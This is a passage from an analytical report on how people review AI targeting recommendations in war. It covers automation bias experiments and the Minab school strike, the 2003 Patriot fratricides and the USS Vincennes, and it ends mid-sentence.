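| Reviewers | Hours each works in the day | Targets | People who see each target | Minutes per target for each reviewer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 24 | 1,000 | 1 | 28.8 |
| 20 | 24 | 1,000 | 2 | 14.4 |
| 20 | 12 | 1,000 | 2 | 7.2 |
| 20 | 8 | 1,000 | 2 | 4.8 |
| 50 | 12 | 1,000 | 2 | 18 |
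| 20 | 12 | 3,000 | 2 | 2.4 |
| 20 | 12 | 300 | 2 | 24 |

These numbers are illustrative and don't describe the Iran campaign. The United States hasn't published how many people reviewed targets there, how long they worked, or how many of the first day's 1,000 targets they had examined before the war. Preparation can greatly increase the time available for each target. The same 20 people, working eight hours a day for 30 days before the first strike, would have almost five hours for each of 1,000 targets.

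Other factors reduce the time reviewers have for each target. If they reject half of the proposals, they have to examine 2,000 to approve 1,000, which halves the time for each. Handovers and meetings take up part of every shift. Targets also arrive unevenly, and ten people who receive 200 in one hour have three minutes for each, even if the rest of the day is quiet.

Reviewers can spend more time on hard targets than on simple ones. With 20 people on 12-hour shifts and one reviewer per target, a staff could spend five minutes on each of 900 simple targets and 99 minutes on each of the 100 hardest. But someone has to decide which targets are simple. If the software does this, a house it has wrongly labelled a barracks could get five minutes of review instead of 99.

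Several of these figures leave enough time to open the original images and check a date. Neither the number of targets nor the length of a review therefore proves how careful the review was. In Wattan's summary of O'Connor's article, Joseph Chapa, a researcher at an applied ethics centre at the University of Massachusetts Boston, says that armies use these systems to decide faster, but checking the results slows them down. Chapa wants the military to train its people in the systems' limits and to set standards for checking their output.

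### Two questions behind the disagreement

Apart from the argument about dignity, much of the disagreement is over two factual questions. The first is whether reviewers add information that the system lacks. Supporters of human approval tend to picture an officer who can question a source, ask for another flight over the target or remember that a building has changed hands. Critics picture someone looking at a finished target package, with no other source and no reason to doubt it. Both kinds of review probably exist, sometimes in the same headquarters. An army could find out which is more common by recording how often reviewers open the underlying evidence, how often they reject a target and how often they turn out to be right.

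The other question is whether speed brings military success. Hegseth promised an "AI-first" strategy in January 2026, and in March Admiral Brad Cooper, who leads US Central Command, said that AI helped commanders make smarter decisions "faster than the enemy can react". The Washington Institute's *AI Accelerated U.S. Operations in Iran* (2026) agrees that the war showed AI can speed up targeting, but adds that analysts must know when to question a recommendation. O'Connor writes that in late November, almost nine months after the first strikes, Iran was still attacking US forces in the region and the Strait of Hormuz was in effect under blockade. Cooper had reported in July that targets were running out, which O'Connor likens to remarks that American leaders made during the wars in Korea and Afghanistan, long before Maven.

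If the United States could hit 1,000 targets in a day, use up most of its list within five months and still not win, spending another ten minutes on each fixed target would probably have done its campaign little harm. One war can't prove that speed is useless, since a slower campaign might have gone worse, and speed matters when a missile is in the air or a launcher is about to move.

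## Why people trust machine advice too much or too little

Human approval stops a wrongful strike only if the reviewer notices that the software is wrong. Psychologists first studied how often people notice such errors in aviation, then in medicine. Newer experiments use military tasks, and their results conflict. In some, people abandon a correct answer because a machine gives a different one. In others, soldiers trust a machine less than they trust a human colleague, or ignore its advice.

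### Why people stop checking

People can avoid the effort of checking by accepting a machine's answer. *Michael is better than Mehmet* quotes the psychologist Kathleen Mosier and colleagues, who wrote that people use a machine's cues as a "heuristic replacement for vigilant information seeking and processing". A heuristic is a mental shortcut, and people keep taking this one because it usually works. For example, an analyst who would once have compared three images of a lorry might read the label "missile launcher" and move on.

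Relying on a machine's advice fails when the machine is wrong. *Black Box Warning* cites a study of software that interprets heart traces. When the software wrongly diagnosed an irregular heartbeat, clinicians accepted the diagnosis in a quarter of cases, and in a tenth this led to drugs the patient didn't need.

Mosier and another psychologist, Linda Skitka, helped establish automation bias in research on flight crews. Michael Hay, a research psychologist at the US Army's leadership centre in Fort Leavenworth, describes NASA's checklist experiments for the Modern War Institute. Some crews used a paper checklist, and others used an electronic one that also gave automated cues about what to do. When the cues were wrong, the electronic-checklist crews were more likely to make the mistake the cues pointed to. They also talked less before deciding. Hay gives no error rates, so his account doesn't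 show how large the effect was. Reduced discussion is a concern for targeting staffs, because a rule that two people must approve each target adds little protection if both defer to the machine's label.

Time pressure and tiredness probably make this worse. According to *Artificial intelligence, bias and clinical safety*, people are least likely to catch a system's errors when it has usually been reliable, they are doing several tasks at once and their shift is ending. A headquarters in the third week of a campaign could easily meet all three conditions. But the evidence on workload is mixed. In *Automation bias in electronic prescribing*, David Lyell and colleagues found that people missed prescribing errors when the software gave no alert, and that they also acted on false alerts. Harder tasks and interruptions made no difference. Correct alerts greatly reduced prescribing errors, so switching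 the software off would have caused mistakes too.

Software can also seem more authoritative than it is. A confidence score of 87 per cent looks like a measurement, even if nobody has tested the detector in that terrain. Language models can add to this impression with fluent explanations. *The unintended negative consequences of artificial intelligence use for psychologists* cites a randomised trial in which doctors showed automation bias when a language model gave them wrong advice. Fluency may have contributed, but *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, found no study that tested this directly.

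Hay adds a motive for following software that is specific to hierarchies. A commander who trusts their own judgement and turns out to be wrong may look reckless, while one who followed the software can say they used the best tool available. This is plausible, but fear of blame could also discourage reliance on software. After a strike on a family home, a commander might find it harder to defend having followed a computer than having followed their best analyst.

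People can also trust machines too little. Distrust grows after a system makes a visible mistake, even if it is normally very reliable. An analyst who once saw the software label a tractor as a tank may ignore its next 50 correct labels. High stakes can have a similar effect. In *The Effect of Military AI on Contemporary Battlefields*, Shereshevsky (2026) criticises other legal scholars for assuming that officers will defer to targeting software while overlooking research on people's reluctance to rely on machines when a lot is at risk.

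### The accuracy paradox

A long run of correct answers can make people worse at catching the next wrong one. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Very experienced radiologists gave the correct rating 82.3 per cent of the time when the suggestion was correct and 45.5 per cent when it was wrong. For inexperienced radiologists, the figures were 79.7 and 19.8 per cent. Everyone saw the ten correct suggestions first, so the experiment can't show how much of the drop those suggestions caused.

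A 2016 review by David Lyell and Enrico Coiera, quoted by Kahn and colleagues, found that people made significantly more automation-bias errors with consistently accurate automation than with automation whose accuracy varied. A likely reason is that checking a very accurate system almost never turns up an error, so it starts to feel like a waste of time. When a system sometimes performs poorly, people are reminded why they check.

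The effect on the number of wrong targets that get through depends on a simple formula:

errors passed = recommendations × machine error rate × reviewer's miss rate

Suppose again that software proposes 1,000 targets and gets 50 of them (5 per cent) wrong. A reviewer who catches 90 per cent of the errors approves 5 wrong targets. With the same software, a reviewer who catches 40 per cent approves 30, six times as many.

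The next table uses the formula to show how better software can lead to more errors. The numbers are invented.

| Software and reviewers | Wrong recommendations per 1,000 | Share of errors the reviewers catch | Errors passed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Older software, alert reviewers | 100 | 80% | 20 |
| Better software, equally alert reviewers | 50 | 80% | 10 |
| Better software, reviewers who have relaxed | 50 | 40% | 30 |
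| Excellent software, no checking at all | 10 | 0% | 10 |

In the third row, the machine makes half as many mistakes as the older one, but the reviewers miss three times as large a share of them, so the number missed rises from 20 to 30. Software that is accurate enough will still beat the older arrangement even if nobody checks its work. In the last row, for example, it is wrong only ten times in 1,000, so at most ten errors can get through. But if bad weather or a new enemy decoy raises its error rate from 1 to 20 per cent, reviewers who no longer check will pass 200 errors.

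The formula leaves out the sound recommendations that a reviewer rejects. Suppose the reviewer who catches 90 per cent of the errors also rejects 10 per cent of the 950 sound recommendations. The reviewer then stops 45 of the 50 wrong targets but also rejects 95 sound recommendations. A commander who went through all 140 rejections would find about twice as many mistaken ones as correct ones, and might well order reviewers to trust the software more, even though this reviewer had caught most of its errors.

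A reviewer who becomes more suspicious usually rejects more correct recommendations as well as more wrong ones. To reduce one kind of mistake without adding to the other, the reviewer needs better evidence about which 50 recommendations are wrong.

### Random advice in a simulated drone strike

*Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill* (Holbrook, Holman and colleagues, 2024) tested how people respond to a robot's advice when they have very little evidence of their own. The researchers reminded participants that mistakes could kill children, then showed them eight images for about two-thirds of a second each, with a symbol marking each one as enemy or civilian. One image then reappeared without its symbol, and participants had to say from memory whether it had been enemy or civilian. A robot gave its opinion, and participants answered again and then chose whether to fire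 a missile.

The robot's opinion was random. It agreed half the time and disagreed half the time, whether or not the participant was right.

| | First experiment | Second experiment |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | 135, in a laboratory | 423, online |
| First answers that were correct | 72.1% | 65.0% |
| Answers reversed after the robot disagreed | 58.3% | 67.3% |
| Final answers that were correct after the robot disagreed | 53.8% | 41.3% |

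There were only two possible answers, so the robot was wrong whenever it disagreed with someone who was right. Most first answers were right, so most of its objections were wrong. In the second experiment, people who heard an objection ended up with the right answer less than half the time.

The robot's appearance made little difference. A life-sized machine in the room had no more influence than its image on a screen, and people reversed 65.1 per cent of their answers even when the advice came from a plain device with a text box. Their own uncertainty mattered more. People who kept their answer had rated their initial confidence at about 66 out of 100, compared with 49 for those who changed it. People who thought the robot intelligent were also more likely to change their minds. Overall, people were less willing to change an answer from "civilian" to "enemy" than from "enemy" to "civilian".

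Deferring to the robot was more reasonable than the results suggest. The participants saw each symbol only briefly and could not look again. The robot had told them that it could make mistakes, but they never learned which answers were right, so they could not discover that its advice was worthless. Holbrook and colleagues acknowledge that the task does not resemble real target identification, and the sample was not military. The experiment is most relevant to an officer who sees a label on a screen and cannot view the original video.

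### A little knowledge of AI

*Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023) asked 9,000 adults in nine countries to judge from the shape of an aircraft's wings and tail whether it belonged to their own military or an enemy's. After five practice rounds with feedback, they did ten test rounds, with seven or ten seconds for each and some features hidden.

In most rounds, participants then received advice from either an "AI algorithm" or a "human analyst". The instructions said this adviser had either completed extensive testing and training or was still undergoing it. The advice was right or wrong at random, and participants could keep or change their answer.

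Horowitz and Kahn expected people who knew nothing about AI to distrust it, people who knew a little to trust it too much, and people who knew a lot to fall in between. Their estimates fit the first two predictions but not the third. The chance of switching after AI advice was 20 per cent for people with the least knowledge and experience of AI, 25 per cent for those in the middle of the scale, and 16 per cent for those at the top.

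Switching doesn't always mean over-reliance, however, because about half the advice was right and many people who switched were correcting a mistake. The top of the curve is also uncertain, because three-quarters of respondents scored below about 0.31 on a scale where the highest score was 0.86. A more useful finding is that, among people who had done badly in practice, those with little background in AI used the algorithm's advice correctly about 50 per cent of the time, compared with nearly 70 per cent for those with more background.

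People who were better at the task also switched less often. Those who got every practice round wrong changed their answer after AI advice more than 25 per cent of the time, compared with 18 per cent for those with a perfect score. Information about whether the algorithm had been extensively tested mainly influenced people who already trusted AI.

### West Point cadets and civilians

Lauren Kahn, Michael Horowitz and Laura Resnick Samotin repeated the aircraft experiment in May 2025 with 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy. They compared the cadets with 702 people from the earlier survey who were 25 or younger and had attended university. They counted mistakes only in the easier rounds with AI advice, where a careful person could work out the right answer from the picture.

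| | Cadets | Civilians |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers in practice | 77% | 52% |
| Trials in the comparison | 516 | 1,592 |
| Followed wrong advice | 20 (3.9%) | 143 (9.0%) |
| Rejected right advice | 229 (44.4%) | 718 (45.1%) |
| Model's estimate of following wrong advice, when the advice was wrong | 8.3% | 18.2% |

By either measure, cadets followed wrong advice less than half as often as civilians. The two pairs of percentages differ because the 3.9 and 9.0 per cent are shares of all trials, including those in which the AI was right, while the statistical model behind the 8.3 and 18.2 per cent used only trials with wrong advice.

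A rough calculation gives almost the same result. If half the advice was wrong, cadets received wrong advice about 258 times and followed it 20 times, or 7.8 per cent. Civilians received it about 796 times and followed it 143 times, or 18 per cent. The model's figures differ slightly because it also adjusted for age, sex, practice scores, knowledge of AI and attitudes to it. The second pair of figures is better for judging a reviewer because it estimates the miss rate in the formula above.

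Kahn and colleagues suggest that West Point's training, which includes AI, explains the difference between cadets and civilians, but they say they can't prove it. The cadets were more cautious about AI. Civilians who thought AI more accurate than humans outnumbered those who disagreed by 27 percentage points, while among cadets those who disagreed led by seven points. Cadets also switched their answers nearly twice as often when the adviser was described as well tested as when it was described as still in training. The description made almost no difference to civilians. Taking account of testing is a good habit, though it couldn't help in this experiment because the advice was random.

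But the cadets were also much better at recognising the aircraft. Civilians got 52 per cent right in practice, when guessing would give 50. Someone who is guessing does no worse by taking an algorithm's advice, while someone who can see that the tail is the wrong shape has good reason to reject it. Adjusting for practice scores didn't remove the gap between the groups, but five practice rounds are a crude test of skill, because a person who guessed every time would have an even chance of getting three or more right.

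If knowing about AI helped the cadets avoid mistakes, people in each group who knew more about it should also have made fewer. But AI background had no significant effect once the model accounted for who was a cadet. The cadets could have made fewer mistakes because of some other part of West Point's training, or because of the kind of person who gets in.

The two surveys were also three years apart, with civilians answering in 2022, the year ChatGPT came out, and cadets in 2025. Kahn and colleagues correctly reply that recognising an aircraft doesn't depend on knowing about technology, but the experiment measures how people react to the words "AI algorithm", and that reaction may well have changed. The civilians also came from nine countries, and the cadets were volunteers who earned a little course credit.

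The experiment couldn't measure errors of omission, in which people miss something because the machine didn't flag it. In rounds without advice, participants gave one answer and moved on, so they had no chance to make this kind of error. In a headquarters, failing to flag a launcher may be as dangerous as wrongly flagging a lorry.

The figures for rejecting correct advice are the least reliable, so there is reason to doubt the apparent finding that both groups were far more likely to reject good advice than to follow bad advice. If the AI was right in about 258 of the cadets' trials, 229 rejections would mean that they turned down correct advice 89 per cent of the time, which is hard to believe of people who usually knew the answer.

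The likely explanation is that Kahn and colleagues count advice as followed only if the participant switched to it. A cadet who answered "enemy", heard the AI agree and kept the answer would then count as having rejected correct advice. Kahn and colleagues acknowledge that their measure can't separate distrust from confidence in one's first answer, but it probably also counts many cases of simple agreement as rejection.

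The result changes after a rough adjustment for how often each group was wrong at first. If cadets were right first time in 77 per cent of trials, as they were during practice, they made about 59 mistakes in the 258 trials and corrected 29, or about half. Civilians would have made about 382 mistakes and corrected 78, or one in five. Cadets were probably less accurate under time pressure than during practice, which would narrow the gap. But even if they were right first time in only 60 per cent of trials, they would have accepted 28 per cent of the corrections, still a higher share than the civilians. On this estimate, the cadets were better both at using good advice and at refusing bad advice, as one would expect if they were simply better at the task.

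The study is therefore good evidence that these cadets handled this task better than these civilians, but much weaker evidence of why. Horowitz told Defense One that cadets' training is "probably not representative of the average military right now" (*West Pointers can be trained to better evaluate, appreciate AI, study finds*, 2026).

### Soldiers who distrust or ignore the machine

The largest experiments on military personnel found too little trust in machine advice. For *Black Box Warfare* (2026), Shereshevsky, Ryan Shandler and Michael Gross built a replica of a real targeting system and tested it on 2,015 Israeli military personnel. Participants were more willing to approve a strike when the information came from human intelligence officers than when it came from software, especially if the strike would cause heavy collateral damage. The gap disappeared when participants received more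 detailed information. Shereshevsky says the team found no evidence of automation bias.

This finding challenges the idea that officers approve whatever the software proposes. But preferring a human source is a mistake only if the software is at least as reliable, and greater caution about a strike that could kill many civilians may be wise. Willingness to approve also doesn't show whether participants could tell a good recommendation from a bad one. The extra detail made them trust the software as much as they trusted the officers, which would be an improvement only if the software was as reliable as the officers.

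The result seems to conflict with the Israeli officer's account of spending about 20 seconds on each name from Lavender. A commenter on Schneier on Security's *AI for Military Support* (2026) wondered whether participants had behaved differently because researchers were watching. Kahn and colleagues think that early reports of reviews lasting only seconds were probably wrong, and that the use of Lavender reflected the level of confidence commanders had chosen to accept. The result and the officer's account could also both be accurate, since a person may distrust software in an experiment and still approve its output quickly when superiors want more targets.

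Australian officer cadets largely ignored AI labels in an experiment reported in *Do AI-Enabled Decision-Support Systems Improve Ethical Choices on the Battlefield?*, by Dobos, Boshuijzen-van Burken and colleagues. The 81 cadets watched video clips of a stranger approaching friendly soldiers. They controlled a remote gun and were allowed to fire only if they saw hostile intent. Some clips had labels like those of object-recognition software, and some of those labels were wrong. Neither the right nor the wrong labels had a statistically significant effect on whether the cadets made the correct decision.

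Participants made mistakes that a label might have prevented. In one set of clips, they chose wrongly more often when the stranger carried a camera than a rifle, and correct labels didn't noticeably help. The researchers had warned them that labels could be inaccurate, so some may have ignored every label. With only 81 participants, the experiment could also have missed a modest effect.

People seem especially reluctant to take moral advice from a machine. In *Robots in the moral loop*, a field study of military ethical decisions, some participants got advice from a robot and others from a human. Those who got the robot's advice often questioned whether it could understand right and wrong. "I do not trust the morals of a computer," one wrote. None said they had followed the advice blindly, although people aren't always aware of what has influenced them.

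Surveys of more senior officers have measured trust but not behaviour. In Modern War Institute's *Trust but Verify*, Paul Lushenko describes surveying officers at the US war colleges in Carlisle and Newport in October 2023. The officers read about a hypothetical war in which American forces used a new AI technology, then rated their trust in it from one to five. Lushenko varied how the technology was used, its results and the human oversight. An officer who gives a system a low rating may still approve its targets, for example at the end of a night shift. Kahn and colleagues conclude from Lushenko's surveys, including one of cadets with Robert Sparrow, that military respondents trust AI in theory but take a conservative view of how armed forces should use and oversee it.

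### Why the results differ

People deferred most when they were least sure of their own answer. Holbrook's participants had only a fading memory of a symbol to rely on, and they usually deferred. The Australian cadets could watch the stranger themselves and ignored the labels. But seeing the evidence isn't enough, since the radiologists had the mammograms in front of them and still followed wrong suggestions. Mammograms and drone images can be hard to read, even for experts.

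Trust may also depend on the type of question. Object recognition seems like a job for a computer, so a person may accept a machine's identification of a vehicle as a launcher but reject its assessment that destroying the launcher is worth ten civilian lives. Targeting software can combine the two in one recommendation, and an officer might then think hard about the expected deaths without questioning the identification.

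None of these military experiments lasted long enough to produce the boredom behind the accuracy paradox. The aircraft task had 10 rounds and Holbrook's had 12, while a reviewer in a campaign may see dozens of targets a day for weeks, most of them correctly identified. Hay wants the Army to run experiments during its large field exercises, such as comparing how often sleep-deprived and well-rested units accept wrong advice.

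## Three failures: Minab, the Patriot batteries and the USS Vincennes

Experiments can't reproduce a real campaign, where tired people work under orders to hurry and their mistakes kill people. Three wartime disasters show how trust failed under those conditions: the US strike on a school in Minab, Iran, in 2026, the loss of two allied aircraft to Patriot missiles in 2003, and the shooting down of an Iranian airliner by the cruiser USS Vincennes in 1988.

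### The strike on the Minab school

The United States and Israel began bombing Iran on the morning of 28 February 2026. About an hour later, around 10:45 local time, missiles hit the Shajarah Tayyebeh elementary school in the southern city of Minab, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026). Airwars (2026) counts at least 157 dead, the vast majority of them children, and at least 95 wounded.

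The fullest account of how the school became a target comes from Bloomberg, whose reporters interviewed officials involved in the Pentagon's internal investigation. The Los Angeles Times carried it in September as *Inside the U.S. ‘kill chain’ that destroyed an Iranian school*. The officials said two Tomahawk cruise missiles struck the building and its grounds, killing more than 150 people, including at least 123 children. They blamed a series of smaller failures and missed opportunities rather than a single disastrous decision.

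The series began with an outdated record, in which US military intelligence still classified the school's site as a facility of Iran's Revolutionary Guard. The land had once belonged to a Guard compound, but its use had changed years earlier. Human Rights Watch (2026) used satellite images to date the inner wall that separated the school from the compound to between February and September 2016. The school also got its own entrance, without a security post. An image from 2018 shows brightly painted walls and a football pitch. The Business Standard's *Bombed Iranian girls' school had vivid website and yearslong online presence* reports that anyone could find the school on the internet.

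An American analyst noticed changes at the site as early as 2019 but logged them in a system that wasn't connected to the main military intelligence database. Staff who opened the target's main record therefore saw the old classification without the analyst's remarks. It isn't public whether the analyst recognised a school or only new construction.

In late February 2026 the Trump administration wanted an opening attack that would paralyse Iran's forces before they could respond. The Guard's navy, which can threaten shipping in the Strait of Hormuz, was high on Central Command's target list. The New Indian Express' *How an AI-assisted ‘Kill Chain’ led to the Minab school strike* reports that negotiations with Iran had collapsed shortly before, leaving staff only days to assess and approve more than 1,000 possible targets. They entered the Minab site into Maven under its old classification,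 and Maven recommended it as a target for the first day.

Staff once needed hours to prepare such a list and work out how each target served the operation's aims. With Maven, much of that work took several minutes. Staff could have spent the time saved looking at recent images, but there is no sign that they did for Minab.

The target then went through further stages of human review, which normally involve intelligence analysts, imagery specialists, lawyers and commanders. Confidence that the site was military stayed high throughout. According to the Ukrainian news site Focus, one official in the investigation told Bloomberg that they had been sure of their intelligence and that Minab showed the danger of being too sure.

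Having several people review a target protects much less against mistakes if they all start from the same record. Suppose each of four reviewers has an even chance of spotting a wrong target. If they check it in different ways, only one wrong target in sixteen gets past all four. If they all read the same database entry, and nothing in it looks wrong, the fourth reviewer will probably miss the mistake for the same reason the first did.

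Some staff at Central Command also expected Maven to flag stale or inconsistent intelligence. The officials who described this to Bloomberg called it over-reliance on AI, but it isn't clear where the expectation came from. Maven brings many sources together on one screen, so a user could easily assume that it also compares them. Two people familiar with Palantir's contracts said that users' understanding of such tools often comes to differ from what the contract provides.

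### The missing civilian-harm review

Nobody from the Pentagon's civilian-harm teams looked at the Minab site before the strike. The Biden administration had built up these teams after a drone strike in Kabul killed ten civilians in August 2021. According to Newswav's *Old intelligence and AI?*, the programme had 200 people, about 30 of them at a specialist centre for civilian protection. Hegseth dismantled most of it. Staffing across several teams fell by roughly 90 per cent, to fewer than 20 people, and Central Command's team went from ten people to one. A few posts were restored during the war.

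Staff shortages only partly explain the missing review. The officials told Bloomberg that commanders had also decided not to involve the remaining staff in planning. Such reviews weren't mandatory but had become routine. A team would map the civilian surroundings of a target, estimate who was likely to be there and suggest less risky ways to attack.

The officials don't know whether this would have saved the school. It might well have, because people who map civilian surroundings look for schools, and this one had a public website. But even the old team of ten would have had 100 targets each if it had received the list of 1,000 in the last few days. It could have done the job properly only by starting earlier, which was possible because the building had been in the same place for years. Bryant, a targeting specialist and former adviser to the programme, also wondered in an interview with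 ProPublica what might have been different. He had lost his job in the cuts, so he isn't a neutral witness, but Bloomberg's officials independently identified the same gap.

### Whether AI was to blame

Officials told The New York Times (2026) in March that new technology was unlikely to have caused the error and that ordinary human error was more likely. A week later, former officers and people familiar with the campaign went further in a Semafor article, *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* (Albergotti, 2026). They said the compound had probably been on a list that people had compiled over decades. By their account, the analysts who kept the list had missed both the changes in the satellite images and public information about the school, or had failed to add this information to the targeting database.

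Albergotti argues that AI would have been unlikely to make this mistake because software can compare far more images and documents than a human staff can. That is plausible if someone has told the system to look for schools, but less convincing for Maven in February, which had access to a great deal of data and still recommended the site.

The article also says that human reviewers would normally look at each target again in the last 24 to 48 hours before a strike. If they noticed something odd, they could ask for software to compare old and new satellite images in detail. Albergotti's sources didn't know whether anyone had asked. If both this account and Bloomberg's are right, some staff were relying on software to raise doubts about a target, but the software that could have found a problem ran only when staff requested it.

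A Palantir spokesperson told Bloomberg that the company isn't responsible for the data in Maven or for spotting flaws in the intelligence, and that no evidence shows its software was at fault. People familiar with its contracts agree that the government is mainly responsible for the quality of the data. Palantir's defense is a good answer to the charge that Maven malfunctioned, but it doesn't address the complaint that some users wrongly thought the system checked the data, or settle whether Palantir or the military should have corrected them. Several former senior officers work for the company, including some with high-level clearances who keep the software running at Central Command's headquarters.

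Bloomberg's officials and the former officers both trace the error to a record that people had failed to update. They differ over why nobody caught it, and the officials were better placed to know because they had seen the results of an investigation. The former officers were speaking less than three weeks after the strike and were mostly describing how the process usually works.

David Petraeus, a retired general and former CIA director, said in October that he believed a person had made the decision to strike and that AI had helped with the targeting. Bloomberg never reported that Maven had ordered the strike, although NDTV's *'Human Pulled The Trigger, Machine Helped'* presents Petraeus's account as different from Bloomberg's.

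### The UN mission's findings

On 17 September, a UN fact-finding mission on Iran reported that it had found reasonable grounds to believe the United States had committed the war crime of launching an indiscriminate attack. Gulf News' *UN-backed experts cite possible US war crimes in Iran strikes* reports that the mission concluded the school building was the intended point of impact, so the missiles had not hit it by missing the base next door.

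Anzalone (2026), in *UN Report*, writes that the United States "intentionally targeted" the school. The mission found that US forces had aimed at the building, but it didn't find that they knew it was full of children. It found that they were reckless, because they were aware of a substantial risk of hitting a civilian object and attacked anyway. The mission concluded that the United States had failed to do everything feasible to verify the target, as the law requires, and that this "went beyond negligence".

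This judgement is harsher than that of the officials Bloomberg cited. They described people who were confident and wrong, and someone truly confident isn't aware of a substantial risk. Both accounts could be true if the people who chose to hurry, or to leave out the civilian-harm staff, knew that some records on such a long list were bound to be outdated. The Asser Institute's *Three questions regarding the US’ strike on the Minab school in Iran* explains that a failure to take precautions isn't a war crime in itself, but that gross failures to verify a target can be evidence of recklessness.

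The Straits Times' *UN mission finds grounds to believe US committed war crimes in Iran* reports that, according to the mission's report, the United States had also relied on intelligence that a senior Iranian commander was at the site. If so, someone had a specific and recent reason to attack the site and should also have had a recent image of it, which is hard to reconcile with the explanation that the record was out of date.

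American officials reject the findings. The White House called the Human Rights Council, which set up the mission, unserious, and the State Department said it gave the report no credibility. Neither explained how the target had passed review. Admiral Brad Cooper of Central Command had offered a partial explanation in May, when he told Congress that the investigation was complex because the school sat on an active cruise missile site, according to The Yeshiva World's *CENTCOM Chief*. The mission found no evidence of military use of the school itself, and missiles elsewhere in a compound don't make a school there a lawful target.

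### What the unpublished investigation leaves open

The Pentagon began its full investigation in March, and officials say it has been nearly complete for months. Members of Congress called for its release on 13 July (Stewart and Ali, *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike*, 2026). The same month, CNN reported that the military had delayed a related intelligence review (cited in The Jerusalem Post, *Pentagon delayed intelligence review into Iran school strike*). On 23 October the investigation was still unpublished and AI's role was unresolved (EconoTimes, *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike*, 2026).

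Until it appears, the claims about Minab rest on very different amounts of evidence. American responsibility for the strike is close to certain, because video, satellite images and the type of missile point to it and Cooper has said the attack "correlated" with US strikes. The outdated classification is also well supported. Commercial images show the walls and the playground, and Just Security notes that, according to several news organisations, a preliminary military inquiry blamed old target coding by the Defense Intelligence Agency.

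The claim that people relied too much on Maven is much weaker. It comes from anonymous officials who said they could share only part of what they knew. They haven't said how many people expected Maven to flag old data, whether any of those people handled the Minab target, or what the screen showed them. The sources also have their own interests. Officers at Central Command may prefer to blame software and staff cuts that others imposed on them, and Palantir has a product to sell.

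Documents could settle most of the open questions about Minab, especially the target folder, the date of the last image anyone opened and Maven's record of who approved what. Boothby (2026) argues in *The 28 February 2026 Minab School Attack* that a proper inquiry should examine all available information, whatever its classification, including mission records and video from the time.

Other old records on the target list may also have led to deaths, but nobody can tell without investigations. Cooper told senators in May that the military wasn't investigating any civilian casualty reports outside Minab and had no "indications" of such incidents, according to Reason's *The U.S. Government's Shifting Excuses for Bombing a School in Iran* (2026). By then Iranian opposition media had documented 1,701 civilian deaths. The UN mission also blamed the United States for a strike on a sports centre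 in Lamerd on the day of the Minab strike, which Central Command denies carrying out.

### Maven's new data check

After the strike, Palantir added a function to Maven that rechecks the intelligence behind a target for reasons to disqualify it. A person familiar with the work told Bloomberg that it had already caught some anomalies. The Yeshiva World's *TARGETING OVERHAUL*, which summarises a later Bloomberg report, describes dozens of changes by Palantir, Central Command and the Pentagon's Maven office. The system can now help analysts judge whether a building is military or civilian. Central Command has also added more publicly available information to its targeting process and tightened the rules for refreshing planned targets before a strike.

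These changes address what went wrong at Minab. A search of public sources would probably have found the school, and it doesn't rely on a tired analyst remembering to do it. But Maven still can't correct the military's authoritative databases, so a wrong record can return in the next plan unless someone fixes it there. Nobody has published how many wrong targets the function misses. Staff once relied on a check that didn't exist. They now have one, but a long run of correct results could make them less likely to check targets themselves.

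### The Patriot batteries in 2003

Patriot is an American air-defence system that shoots down aircraft and missiles. Its software tracks each object on radar, classifies it from its speed, height and path, and can fire automatically. During the invasion of Iraq, Patriot batteries destroyed two allied aircraft that the system had classified as missiles.

The first was a British Tornado, which was returning to its base in Kuwait on 23 March 2003. The Patriot system classified it as an incoming anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radar transmitters. The battery's crew checked for the coded radio reply that friendly aircraft send and got none. They had about a minute to decide and fired in self-defence, killing both men in the Tornado.

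The British Ministry of Defence's board of inquiry, which published its findings in 2004, identified several causes. The criteria for classifying an object as an anti-radiation missile were too broad, because they covered many types of missile from around the world instead of the threats Iraq posed. The Tornado's identification equipment had probably failed. The battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so the crew lacked the wider picture of air traffic that other units had. The crew were fully trained, but they had learned to react quickly and trust the system, with little practice in recognising false alarms. The board thought that if they had waited, the software would probably have reclassified the aircraft as its flight path changed.

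On 2 April a Patriot battery shot down a US Navy F/A-18 near Karbala and killed its pilot, Lieutenant Nathan White. This time the system had falsely reported a ballistic missile. Paul Scharre writes in *Army of None* (2018) that after the loss of the Tornado, crews had orders to keep their launchers on standby. When the false missile appeared, an officer ordered the launchers made ready. The system was in automatic mode, so it fired as soon as they were ready. The standby order had put a person back in control, but the officer apparently didn't realise that making the launchers ready would cause them to fire.

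In a 2005 report on Patriot's performance, the Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, found that the system operated largely automatically and that crews were "trained to trust the system's software". That made sense for the heavy missile attacks Patriot was designed for, but in Iraq the batteries engaged only nine ballistic missiles, while coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 missions.

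With some 60 Patriot units in the region, this meant up to about 2.5 million occasions on which a battery could have observed a friendly aircraft. The true number was lower because most flights never came near most batteries, but even an error rate of one in a million could have produced two or three mistakes. Almost everything in the sky was friendly, so a crew that saw "missile" on the display had more reason to doubt it than the display indicated.

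### The USS Vincennes in 1988

The Vincennes carried Aegis, then the most advanced air-defence system in the US Navy. On 3 July 1988 the ship was fighting Iranian gunboats in the Strait of Hormuz when Iran Air Flight 655 took off from Bandar Abbas for Dubai. The crew decided that the airliner was an F-14 fighter coming to attack them. They fired two missiles and killed all 290 people on board.

Rear Admiral William Fogarty, who led the Navy's investigation, had the data that Aegis recorded. It showed an aircraft climbing steadily along a commercial air route and sending a transponder code consistent with a civilian flight. But crew members in the ship's combat centre had reported that it was descending and speeding up towards them. One had also picked up a code associated with Iranian F-14s. Fogarty thought this code probably came from a military aircraft at Bandar Abbas, because the operator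 had left the identification equipment pointed at the airport after the airliner departed.

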